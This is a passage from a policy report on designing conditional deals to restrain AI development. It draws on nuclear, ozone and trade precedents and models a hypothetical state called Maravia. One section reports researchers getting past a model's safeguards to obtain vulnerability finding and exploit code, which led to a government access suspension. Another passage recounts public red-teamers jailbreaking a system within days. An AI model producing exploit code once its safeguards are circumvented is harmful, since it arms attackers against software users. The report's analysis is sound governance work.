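The next attempt involved the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. In a joint statement on 19 September 2005, they adopted the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action" (Six-Party Talks, 2005). North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons but tested one in October 2006.

The parties agreed on a first exchange in February 2007. North Korea would shut down Yongbyon and readmit inspectors within 60 days, and the others would start delivering 50,000 tons of oil. North Korea shut the site in July, three months late. The second phase was more ambitious. The table summarizes it, based mainly on Kim's (2010) chronology in *The Torturous Dilemma*.

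| Date | North Korea | The other parties |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2007 | Promises to disable three plants and declare all its nuclear programmes by the end of the year | Promise energy aid equal to 1 million tons of oil in total; the United States also promises to ease sanctions |
| January 2008 | Has completed 8 of 11 disablement steps, but the United States rejects its declaration | Have delivered about a fifth of the oil |
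| February 2008 | Slows the removal of fuel rods from 80 a day to 30 | Remain behind on deliveries |
| 26–27 June | Declares about 38 kilograms of plutonium and blows up a cooling tower | The United States lifts some sanctions and gives 45 days' notice of taking North Korea off its terrorism list |
| 11 August | Has not accepted the American inspection plan | The United States keeps it on the list |
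| August–September | Stops disablement, removes seals and bars inspectors | Continue talks |
| 11–12 October | Resumes disablement | The United States takes it off the list after a mostly oral deal on inspections |
| November–December | Denies having agreed to sampling and refuses a written inspection agreement | The United States announces a halt to energy aid; China and Russia say they will continue |

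Small steps worked well for disputes about oil. When deliveries fell behind, North Korea removed fewer fuel rods each day, which put pressure on the other parties without ending the deal.

The dispute over inspections was harder to contain because the October agreement, the Six-Party Talks' *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), required a "complete and correct" declaration but contained no procedure for checking it, which the parties had left for the third phase. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, acknowledged that the United States was moving verification into the second phase. North Korea could fairly complain that the United States had changed the terms for a step already taken. But the Americans had good reason to want checks, since the plutonium figure was at or below the low end of their estimates and the formal declaration did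 not cover enrichment. The negotiators could have avoided the conflict by putting the declaration and its verification in the same step.

North Korea also could not be sure which of its actions would bring the next delivery. China and Russia tied their aid to disablement, while South Korea tied its aid to verification. Japan delivered none of its 200,000 tons because of an unrelated dispute over Japanese citizens whom North Korea had abducted. By March 2009, North Korea had received about three-quarters of the promised total.

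The approaching end of George W. Bush's presidency may also have created a last round. Kim reports that analysts suspected North Korea of waiting for the Obama administration, and North Korea seemed to want to hold back inspections for later bargaining. North Korea launched a long-range rocket in April 2009, expelled the inspectors, and tested another nuclear device in May.

Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, visited Yongbyon in February 2008. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2008*, he concluded that North Korea had decided to end plutonium production permanently if the other parties kept their promises, but had retained the means to restart it. Visitors later found a modern centrifuge plant in one of the buildings where he had inspected disabled equipment. North Korea may therefore have sacrificed less than it appeared to by giving up the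 old plant.

### Iran, 2013 to 2019

Iran had suspended enrichment before, under a November 2004 agreement with Britain, France and Germany. By August 2005 it had resumed converting uranium into the form that centrifuges use, and it then resumed enrichment, as *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2008) recounts.

The E3+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (24 November 2013) was an interim deal that exchanged modest steps for six months at a time. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, diluted half of its 20 percent stock and kept the rest as oxide for reactor fuel. It also stopped expanding its main nuclear sites and gave inspectors daily access to two of them. In return, the United States and the EU suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and cars, and let Iran recover some of its oil money held abroad. The two sides could renew the deal, so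 neither could be sure which period would be the last. They kept renewing it until they reached a full agreement.

Under that agreement, concluded on 14 July 2015, Iran had to take its largest steps first. Erästö's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists the limits: enrichment to 3.67 percent, a stock of 300 kilograms, and 5,060 operating centrifuges at one site. Iran also had to send surplus material abroad and redesign its reactor at Arak to produce little plutonium. The United States and the EU lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps.

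The United States left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and later restored all the sanctions it had waived. Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments looked for ways to compensate it. On 8 May 2019, Iran announced that it would drop some of its commitments every 60 days unless those governments succeeded.

Iran began with breaches that had little immediate military value. According to Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019), exceeding the limits on heavy water and enriched uranium would pose no near-term proliferation risk. In July, Iran exceeded the stockpile limit and enriched uranium to about 4.5 percent. It abandoned the limits on centrifuge research in September and resumed enrichment at the underground Fordow site in November. It promised to return to compliance once the other parties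 met its demands.

Iran was applying action for action in reverse, but the governments it was pressing could not provide what it wanted. The European trade channel did not operate in 2019, and a French plan for a credit line needed an American waiver that the Trump administration would not grant. The United States had also withdrawn the waivers that let Iran ship out surplus uranium and heavy water, which made the limits harder to keep. The Europeans responded to Iran's later steps by threatening to start the process that could restore United Nations sanctions. Iran went much further in 2021, when it began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

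### What each side could take back

North Korea could undo its freeze quickly, and it announced the restart within weeks of losing its oil shipments. The disablement in the second deal was meant to keep the plants out of use for at least a year. The providers could stop further shipments but could not recover the oil North Korea had burned, and KEDO's unfinished reactors were of little use to anyone.

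In Iran's case, the side providing benefits could reverse its steps more easily. An American president could restore sanctions with a signature, while Iran had to enrich new uranium to replace what it had sent away. Its stock of enriched uranium was just over the limit on 1 July 2019 and 84 percent above it by November.

The redesign of Arak lasted longer than the other limits. At the end of 2019, Iran had not resumed building the original reactor, and the United States had kept the waiver that let other countries help with the conversion. So both sides kept the part of the deal that would have taken Iran the most work to undo. Iran's claim that all its 2019 steps were reversible was only partly true. It could put advanced centrifuges back into storage, but its engineers would remember what they had learned from testing them.

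An exchange is safest when both sides would need about the same time to undo their steps. If the provider can withdraw a benefit in a day but the recipient needs a year to undo its restraint, the recipient bears most of the risk. The provider is at risk if the recipient can undo its steps faster.

### Matching AI restraints with benefits

AI restraints also vary in how long they take to undo. Engineers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so Maravia could resume a paused training run from the latest copy within days. Rebuilding a data centre takes much longer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites build times of about four months for the fastest large data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre.

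| Restraint | Time needed to undo it | Matching benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | Days | Hosted model access, renewed monthly |
| Sealing chips under inspection | Days | Rented compute for permitted work |
| Storing chips abroad | Weeks or months, if the host country returns them | Access guaranteed for a similar period |
| Dismantling a data centre and destroying its chips | At least 4 to 12 months, and longer if new chips are hard to get | A lump sum, or the weights of an older model |
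| Deleting a trained model | Weeks or months of retraining, or minutes if someone kept a copy | Very little, because inspectors cannot rule out a hidden copy |

Destroying the chips matters more than demolishing the building, because if Maravia only moved the chips to a warehouse, it could install them somewhere else. The coalition would then have given a permanent benefit in exchange for temporary restraint. If Maravia destroyed the chips, a lump sum would be safer for the coalition than usual, because Maravia could not quickly resume training after collecting the money.

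The two sides could also agree that Maravia would destroy the chips one hall at a time and receive a payment for each hall. For the last hall, the coalition could put the money in escrow until inspectors confirmed the destruction, so that neither side had to trust the other with the final step.

Pauses and subscriptions can alternate much faster than reactors and oil shipments. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to about 0.99 a month. With monthly rounds, Maravia would continue even if it saw a 39 percent chance each month that the coalition would stop before the next round. But inspectors would have to confirm each pause within the month, and the provider would have to agree beforehand on what they could examine. Otherwise, a dispute like the one in 2008 could arise over access to a data centre.

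### How a deal might be relaxed

The rules for ending an agreement determine whether the two sides can anticipate a last tranche. Finke examined eight international agreements, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke considers an agreement between NATO members and China that limits the compute used to train a model. The members could raise the limit in stages, and a high enough limit would end the restraint in practice. The difficulty is deciding when each increase is safe.

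A fixed date is easy to verify but reveals little about the danger. Developers who expected the agreement to expire could also use the final months to prepare for larger training runs. Tying an increase to safety research would track the danger better, but it requires a reliable test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Members who raised the limit based on the first result would have done so too soon.

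Members could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit in place could deliberately cause an incident. A lack of incidents with today's models would also be weak evidence about more powerful models.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, subject to the members' agreement. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave because of extraordinary events after giving four months' notice. Finke chose that notice period so that members could respond if an outsider obtained enough chips and started building a large data centre. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

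If the coalition's benefits also ended after five years, Maravia would know which tranche was the last. A possible extension would help only if Maravia thought it likely, and the extension would have its own final round. Relaxing the limits could reduce the problem. If a higher limit reduced Maravia's loss in the last step from 6 to 2, later trade worth only 0.25 a year would be enough to keep it compliant. The 2013 accord with Iran planned a similar ending, with Iran's nuclear programme eventually treated like that of any other treaty member without nuclear weapons.

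Four months' notice would be too short for Maravia if it had already destroyed its chips. The coalition could agree to give more notice before ending benefits than Maravia had to give before ending its restraint, and could lengthen its own notice period each time Maravia gave up something it could not quickly rebuild.

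## Suspending benefits in stages

Inspectors make mistakes, such as counting the same chips twice or taking a bank's new data centre for a hidden training site. If every finding of a breach ends a recipient's benefits for good, some governments that kept their word will lose theirs, and the rest will know it could happen to them.

### What a false finding costs

Suppose Maravia complies, receives benefits worth 1 a year and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each year, there is a 5 percent chance that inspectors wrongly report a breach. Without false findings, membership would be worth 10. If a finding ends the benefits permanently, membership is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. If a finding only suspends them for a year, membership is worth about 9.6.

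The milder rule also penalizes real violators less. If a finding ends all benefits, a violator who is caught loses everything from the next year on, worth about 6.2 today. If a finding suspends benefits for a year, the violator loses 0.9. Switching to the milder rule makes membership 39 percent more valuable but cuts the penalty by 86 percent.

A ladder of penalties that rise with repetition or gravity offers better terms.

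| Rule | Value of membership if Maravia complies | Loss if inspectors report a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding ends the benefits | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Any finding suspends them for a year | 9.6 | 0.9 |
| One-year suspension, then a permanent end on the second finding | 8.8 | 2.4, then 6.2 |
| The same, but five clean years wipe out the first finding | 9.1 | 1.8, then at least 7.3 |
| A minor finding brings a warning and a grave one ends the benefits | 9.6 | 0 if minor, 8.6 if grave |

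The last rule does best on both counts, but only because of the assumption that nine in ten false findings concern minor matters. Maravia then has just a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing all its benefits by mistake. Membership is also worth more, so Maravia has more to lose by cheating.

### The parts of a ladder

Each stage needs a trigger that both sides can recognise, such as "a report more than 14 days late". The two sides would argue every time over whether a vaguer trigger, such as "a failure to cooperate in good faith", had been met.

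The standard of proof should rise with the penalty. Barnett and Scher list the design of an escalation ladder among the open research questions for an AI halt. They suggest saving slower, more reliable checks for when the first monitors raise an alarm. For example, a satellite image might justify sending inspectors, but cutting off benefits would require evidence the inspectors found on site.

A stricter standard of proof reduces false findings but also lets some real violators escape. Suppose a false finding can also hit a country that is cheating, ending its benefits for good without exposing its secret project. In the basic case, a 5 percent yearly risk of such a finding lowers the largest W that the threat deters from 27.5 to 16.5. Cutting that risk to 0.5 percent raises the figure to 25.9 if inspectors still catch as many real projects. If the stricter standard also lowers their yearly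 chance of catching a real project from 0.2 to 0.15, the figure is 19.8. If that chance falls to 0.1, the figure is 15.3, which is lower than under the looser standard. In this example, the stricter standard therefore improves deterrence if it reduces the chance of detection by a quarter, but weakens it if it halves that chance.

The designers then have to choose what stops at each stage. Benefits that the provider can restore quickly, such as rented compute, suit the early stages. Services that patients depend on should stop last or not at all. Officials can apply such a test, as they did when they sorted Iran's projects in 2007.

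A deadline for replying stops the recipient from stalling, and an expiry date stops the provider from leaving the suspension in place through inertia.

The recipient also needs a way to regain its benefits, through steps that its government can take and inspectors can confirm. The IAEA's members named no such steps when they stopped assistance to Israel in 1981, and the suspension lasted thirteen years.

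### Ostrom's villages

The best-known case for graduated penalties comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), she surveyed her work on communities that managed their own fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Where these arrangements lasted, penalties usually depended on the seriousness and context of the offence. A farmer who took water out of turn might pay a token fine the first time and face a much harsher penalty if he kept doing it. The small fine showed him that his neighbours had noticed, without driving out someone who had made a mistake or had a desperate year.

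Graduated sanctions are one of eight principles that Ostrom drew from these cases. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 later studies and found the principles well supported overall. But Ostrom derived them from institutions that had already survived a long time. Small fines can be enough in a community where few people cheat, so mild penalties may partly result from cooperation rather than cause it.

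Agreements between states can differ from village arrangements in who monitors compliance and who chooses the penalties. In *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, the monitors are the users themselves or are at least partly accountable to them, and cheap local forums settle disputes quickly. Maravia's inspectors might answer mainly to the provider. Van Klingeren and Buskens argue in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* that people cooperate more under penalties they have chosen, which they see as more legitimate. A recipient that signs a text drafted in Washington has had very little say in the penalties.

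The offences also differ. A neighbour can see a diverted ditch, and the harm is usually over by the next harvest, whereas the owner of a forbidden model can keep it in a hidden data centre and copy it. Villagers also see enough small thefts to learn which fines work, but an AI agreement might have ten members and one serious breach, with no chance to adjust the penalty afterwards.

### The Montreal Protocol

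The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has graduated responses for when states fail to comply. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* has three steps, which are assistance, cautions, and suspension of specific rights and privileges. Those rights and privileges can include trade, technology transfer and funding. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million of this funding for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries comply, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

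The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)* sets out three ways a case can begin. A party can complain about another party, the secretariat can raise a problem it finds in the data, or a party can report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and failed. A ten-member committee then looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations to the yearly meeting of the parties.

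Self-reporting seems to carry little risk. In September 2025, Israel told the secretariat that in 2024 it had consumed 4.33 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are used mainly in cooling equipment. Its limit was 1.6 tonnes, and it blamed wartime needs for the excess. The committee asked Israel for a plan to return to compliance. A response like that might persuade Maravia to admit to an old training run.

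The procedure has also dealt well with false findings. In November 2025 the parties declared Zambia in breach because its reported consumption of another group of coolants was 23 percent over the limit. Zambia then discovered that it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and again as their ingredients. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), Zambia checked the corrected figures against customs records, and the committee closed the case in July 2026. Zambia lost some reputation in the meantime, but nothing else.

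Such errors are common. The same report lists 13 countries whose possible breaches the secretariat had identified earlier. Eight of them, including Zambia, turned out to be compliant once they had corrected their data or the baselines for their limits. These were mostly suspicions rather than formal findings, and a country can try to avoid a finding of breach by revising its figures, though the committee has refused revisions that lacked evidence. Still, if the first step had been expulsion, the treaty would have lost several members because of record-keeping errors.

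The parties have used the top step once, against North Korea, which had broken its HCFC limits in 2019 and agreed to a plan to return to compliance by 2023. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* gives the country's later overshoots in tonnes, weighted by how much each chemical damages the ozone layer.

| Year | Production | Limit | Consumption | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
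| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

The parties to the Montreal Protocol cautioned North Korea three times. In 2025 the Implementation Committee gave it until 15 September to explain itself and submit a new plan, and warned that it would otherwise recommend that the parties consider a suspension (Ozone Secretariat, *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*). That November the parties suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and other members until its data show that it complies or the parties decide otherwise. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) called the recommendation a first under the treaty.

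Unlike many of the lenders described earlier, the parties carried out their threat, but they lost almost nothing by doing so. No member had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so North Korea's figures for 2024 imply net imports of about 30 tonnes that no exporter had reported. Either the figures are wrong or the chemicals arrived through trade that a formal suspension would not affect.

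Help, the bottom step, was also missing. North Korea replied that its plan had always depended on technical and financial help, which United Nations sanctions had stopped. The UN Environment Programme could still have offered information and places at meetings, but North Korea had not asked for them. By July 2026 North Korea had not reported its 2025 data, and the committee was looking for a reliable way to contact it. A provider that starts with help has to make sure no other penalty blocks that help.

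### Cambodia's trade preferences

The EU had far more to withdraw from Cambodia. Its Everything But Arms scheme lets the poorest countries export everything except weapons to the EU duty-free, provided they respect basic human and labour rights. The European Commission's *Commission decides to partially withdraw Cambodia's preferential access to the EU market* (2020) put Cambodia's exports to the EU at €5.4 billion in 2018, or 45 percent of its total exports. Nearly all of those exports to the EU used the scheme.

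In November 2017 Cambodia's supreme court dissolved the main opposition party and banned 118 of its politicians for five years. The ruling party won every seat in parliament the next July. The EU opened proceedings on 11 February 2019, monitored the country for six months, sent it a report and gave it a month to answer. On 12 February 2020 it decided to withdraw trade preferences for some products from 12 August, eighteen months after the proceedings opened.

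The withdrawal covered sugar, travel goods, and some clothing and footwear, which made up about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, or roughly 9 percent of its total exports. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2020), officials kept the other preferences to protect workers and the country's development, and because Cambodia had cooperated and made some progress. The EU may restore the withdrawn preferences if Cambodia fully addresses the violations.

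*The European Union's Withdrawal of Trade Preferences for Cambodia* (Tanaka, 2021) compared clothing and footwear that lost the preferences with similar goods that kept them. EU imports of the affected goods fell by 33.6 percent but did not stop, since exporters could still sell at the ordinary tariff. If the same fall applied to all €944 million of affected trade, Cambodia lost about €317 million a year, or 7 percent of its sales to the 27 EU countries. Tanaka's data end in March 2021, so the long-run loss may differ.

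Exporters used the notice period to rush shipments, and imports of the affected goods rose by 33.6 percent in July 2020, the last full month before the tariffs. A recipient that knows it will lose its rented compute in six months could likewise run it at full capacity until then.

Politically, the threat won only the concessions that were easier for the government to make. The European Commission's *Cambodia loses duty-free access to the EU market over human rights concerns* (2020) acknowledged tangible progress on labour rights and on land disputes in the sugar industry. But the ruling party did not let its opponents compete. In 2023 a court sentenced the dissolved party's leader, Kem Sokha, to 27 years for treason, and election officials barred the largest remaining opposition party from that year's vote. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, still describes the preferences as partly suspended.

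A larger withdrawal might not have achieved more, because garment workers and factory owners bore most of the loss, while the government risked losing power if it gave in. But the EU could have withdrawn more benefits after the events of 2023 and did not, so Cambodia's leaders could reasonably conclude that no further withdrawal would follow.

### A ladder for an AI agreement

The following ladder is only an illustration, and its figures are invented.

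| Stage | Trigger | Proof | What stops | Time limit | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | A report more than 14 days late | Date of receipt | Nothing, and the coalition offers help | 30 days, then stage 2 | File the report |
| 2. Freeze on growth | Three late reports in two years, or refusing inspectors entry for 48 hours | Inspectors' log | New accounts and extra compute | 30 days, then stage 3 | Admit the inspectors and file all reports |
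| 3. Suspension | More than 500 undeclared chips nationwide, or a run slightly over the limit | Two independent kinds of evidence | All rented compute, and model access for research and defence | Six months, renewable on fresh evidence | Surrender the chips and pass two inspections |
| 4. Cut-off | A confirmed forbidden training run | Direct evidence from the site or its hardware | Everything except services for hospitals and the power grid | Three years | Destroy the chips used and comply throughout |

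With hospitals and the grid exempt, stage 4 would cost Maravia 15 a year instead of 45. The present value of that loss is about 37 over three years, compared with 135 if the cut-off were permanent. Letting Maravia regain its benefits after three years removes almost three-quarters of the penalty. But it also gives Maravia a reason to stop after it has been caught, because a country that can never regain its benefits has nothing more to lose by finishing the model.

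### Staying just below each step

Maravia could keep its violations just short of what would trigger the next stage. For example, it might file every report 13 days late, which is almost half the 29 days that the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier needs for a run of 10^25 operations. Maravia could also split a forbidden training run into smaller permitted runs, saving the partly trained model after each one and loading it at the start of the next. To prevent this, the rules would have to count all the computation used to train a model, across all runs.

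A threshold is safe if a country that stays just below it can do little harm. With 499 undeclared chips, the same run would take about 580 days, which leaves inspectors plenty of time. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a tenth, the run would take only 58 days, so the number of chips that triggers stage 3 would have to fall along with the limit on training.

Repeated breaches are harder to handle. Suppose a small breach is worth 0.2 to Maravia and a first offence brings only a warning. If the coalition treats every breach as a first offence, Maravia can cheat every year and gain 2.0 in total. If two clean years clear its record, it can cheat every third year and gain 0.74. A permanent record would limit it to one breach with only a warning, but false findings would stay on the record too. If each honest member had a 5 percent chance of a false finding each year, 26 percent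 of them would have two or more within 20 years. The coalition could let minor findings expire slowly and keep serious ones for longer.

Keeping the thresholds secret would make them harder to exploit, but then Maravia could not be sure it was complying. Surprise inspections under published rules avoid that problem.

### Breakout faster than the ladder

A recipient that moves fast enough can finish a forbidden run before the penalties begin. Under the ozone procedure, a country has three months to answer a complaint, the committee normally meets twice a year, and the full group of parties meets once a year. With 10,000 chips, Maravia could complete three forbidden runs before its first reply was due. Even the 30-day limit in stage 2 is a day too long to stop the first run.

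Grave breaches should therefore go straight to stage 4, but the evidence for that stage takes time to gather. MIRI proposes a faster process for its own agreement, in which an executive council could order more monitoring, require a country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. MIRI sets deadlines of hours and days in the hope that other members will wait for a ruling before acting on their own. It accepts that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires.

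The coalition could also freeze rented compute for a week on weaker evidence, and restore it automatically unless inspectors confirm the breach. An honest recipient with a 5 percent yearly chance of a mistaken freeze would expect to lose about a thousandth of a year's benefits. Capping the freezes at two a year would prevent a hostile official from using them as a hidden cut-off, since Maravia could lose at most 4 percent of its yearly benefits this way.

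A freeze stops the run only if Maravia is using the coalition's machines. If it owns the chips, it can finish the model and face stage 4 afterwards.

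## Who decides that benefits should stop

Before any penalty applies, someone has to rule that Maravia has broken the agreement. The coalition could leave that ruling to the provider, a vote of the members or an independent tribunal. It could also make suspension automatic once a member complains, unless some body votes to prevent it.

Who decides affects how quickly benefits stop and how often the decision is wrong. The decision-maker can err by stopping benefits for reasons other than a breach (abuse) or by failing to stop them after a real one (deadlock).

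| Who decides | Speed | Resistance to abuse | Resistance to deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider alone | Hours | Low, because nobody else has to agree | High in law, but the provider may spare allies and customers |
| A vote of members | Days to a year, depending on when they meet | Moderate, but lower if the provider's allies vote with it | Moderate under majority rule, very low if every member has a veto |
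| An independent tribunal | Months to years | High | Low if one member can block the appointment of judges |
| Automatic suspension unless a body objects | A fixed period, such as 30 days | Low if any one member can start it | High |

### The provider alone: the American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

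Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, as the company recounts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

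Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A provider that wanted to cut off only Maravia would have to identify the Maravian accounts beforehand.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested eight other models and found that all could write the same exploit code. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted its product back on sale. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*.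 Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat, so customers who lost access could not judge who was right.

Mythos 5, the more powerful model, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted its licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still arranging with the government to give Mythos 5 to more organisations, including foreign ones.

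In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The first condition would let him cut off access again even if Anthropic kept all its commitments.

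The order followed a reported way to bypass a model's safeguards, and it cut off foreign users regardless of what their governments had done. Because it did not enforce an agreement on restraint, it provides no evidence on whether the threat of a cut-off deters breakout. It does show how quickly an American official can end access and how little he has to prove first. Allied governments noticed this when they reconsidered their fallbacks.

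### What the order rested on

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets officials require a licence if they see an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

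Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the customer received neither the technology nor its source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

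Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument, that access gives away some of the technology because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules for foreigners inside the United States do not treat handing over such a program as an export. The essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A Maravian hospital could not rely on such a lawsuit for protection, since this one began 11 days into a 19-day suspension.

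No other department had to agree to the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risk.

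### White House control after June

The government's influence over access grew after it lifted the order. In July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, companies would need government approval before including a partner in a launch, according to Quartz (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

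OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in early July. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate, so it is hard to regard later cooperation as fully voluntary.

In August the leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of new models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or who counts as a trusted partner. If the same officials kept the terms of a conditional bargain private, Maravia could not know what conduct would let it keep its access.

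Leaving the decision to the provider does not guarantee firmness either, as the yearly certificates for Pakistan showed.

### A vote of members

A vote makes it harder for one government to stop benefits over an unrelated quarrel, and how much harder depends on the majority required. Suppose seven members vote on whether to stop Maravia's benefits. Each has a 70 percent chance of voting yes after a real breach and a 20 percent chance after a false accusation.

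| Votes needed | Chance of a cut-off after a real breach | Chance after a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 87% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 65% | 0.5% |
| 7 of 7 | 8% | About 1 in 78,000 |

These figures make a simple majority look like a good compromise, but they assume that members decide independently. If the provider and two allies always vote for a cut-off, they need only one of the other four votes, and the chance that a false accusation succeeds rises from 3.3 to 59 percent. If three members always protect Maravia instead, the chance of a cut-off after a real breach falls from 87 to 24 percent.

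A large majority does not prove that a decision follows the rules, as the IAEA's vote against Israel in 1981 showed. An AI coalition could reduce this problem by having inspectors establish the facts and members vote only on the penalty. Members could still refuse to punish a friendly state, but they could not deny the breach.

How quickly members can decide to stop benefits depends mostly on when they meet. A yearly meeting like the ozone treaty's would be far too slow. A small council on permanent call could vote within a day, but governments would compete harder for its seats because each one would matter more.

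### An independent tribunal: the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the best-known system in which governments need a legal body's permission to withdraw benefits from each other. These benefits are *concessions*, such as a promise to keep a tariff below a certain level.

A World Trade Organization member that believes another has broken the rules can bring a case before a panel, usually of three people. Until 2019, either side could appeal the panel's ruling to a standing Appellate Body. The loser gets a reasonable time to comply. If it does not, the winner can ask to suspend concessions, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The members must grant this request unless all of them, including the winner, agree to refuse it, so a government friendly to the loser cannot block it alone.

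If the loser disputes the size of the penalty, arbitrators decide. The penalty must be equivalent to the harm the breach causes and must end when the loser complies. These limits would reassure Maravia, because a provider could not cut off all benefits over a late report.

WTO dispute settlement is slow. The United States complained about European subsidies for Airbus in October 2004 and got permission in October 2019 to retaliate against $7.5 billion of trade a year. WTO penalties also generally apply only to future harm, so a government can keep what it gained while the case was running. That weakness is tolerable in trade disputes because the harm usually stops when the subsidy does. If Maravia used the delay to finish a forbidden model, it would still have the model after it lost the case.

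The tribunal also depends on governments to keep it running. Appointments to the Appellate Body required every member's agreement. The United States, which accused the judges of exceeding their powers and missing deadlines, blocked new appointments from 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, fewer than the three needed to hear an appeal.

World Trade Organization panels still hear cases, but a loser can now appeal to a body that has no judges. While the appeal is pending, members cannot adopt the ruling, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Indonesia filed such an appeal in December 2022, after losing a case the European Union brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore. A group of members that includes the EU and China set up a substitute appeal system in 2020, but it binds only those that join, and the United States has not joined. In 2021 the EU changed its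 law so that it could retaliate without permission if an opponent blocked a case with such an appeal.

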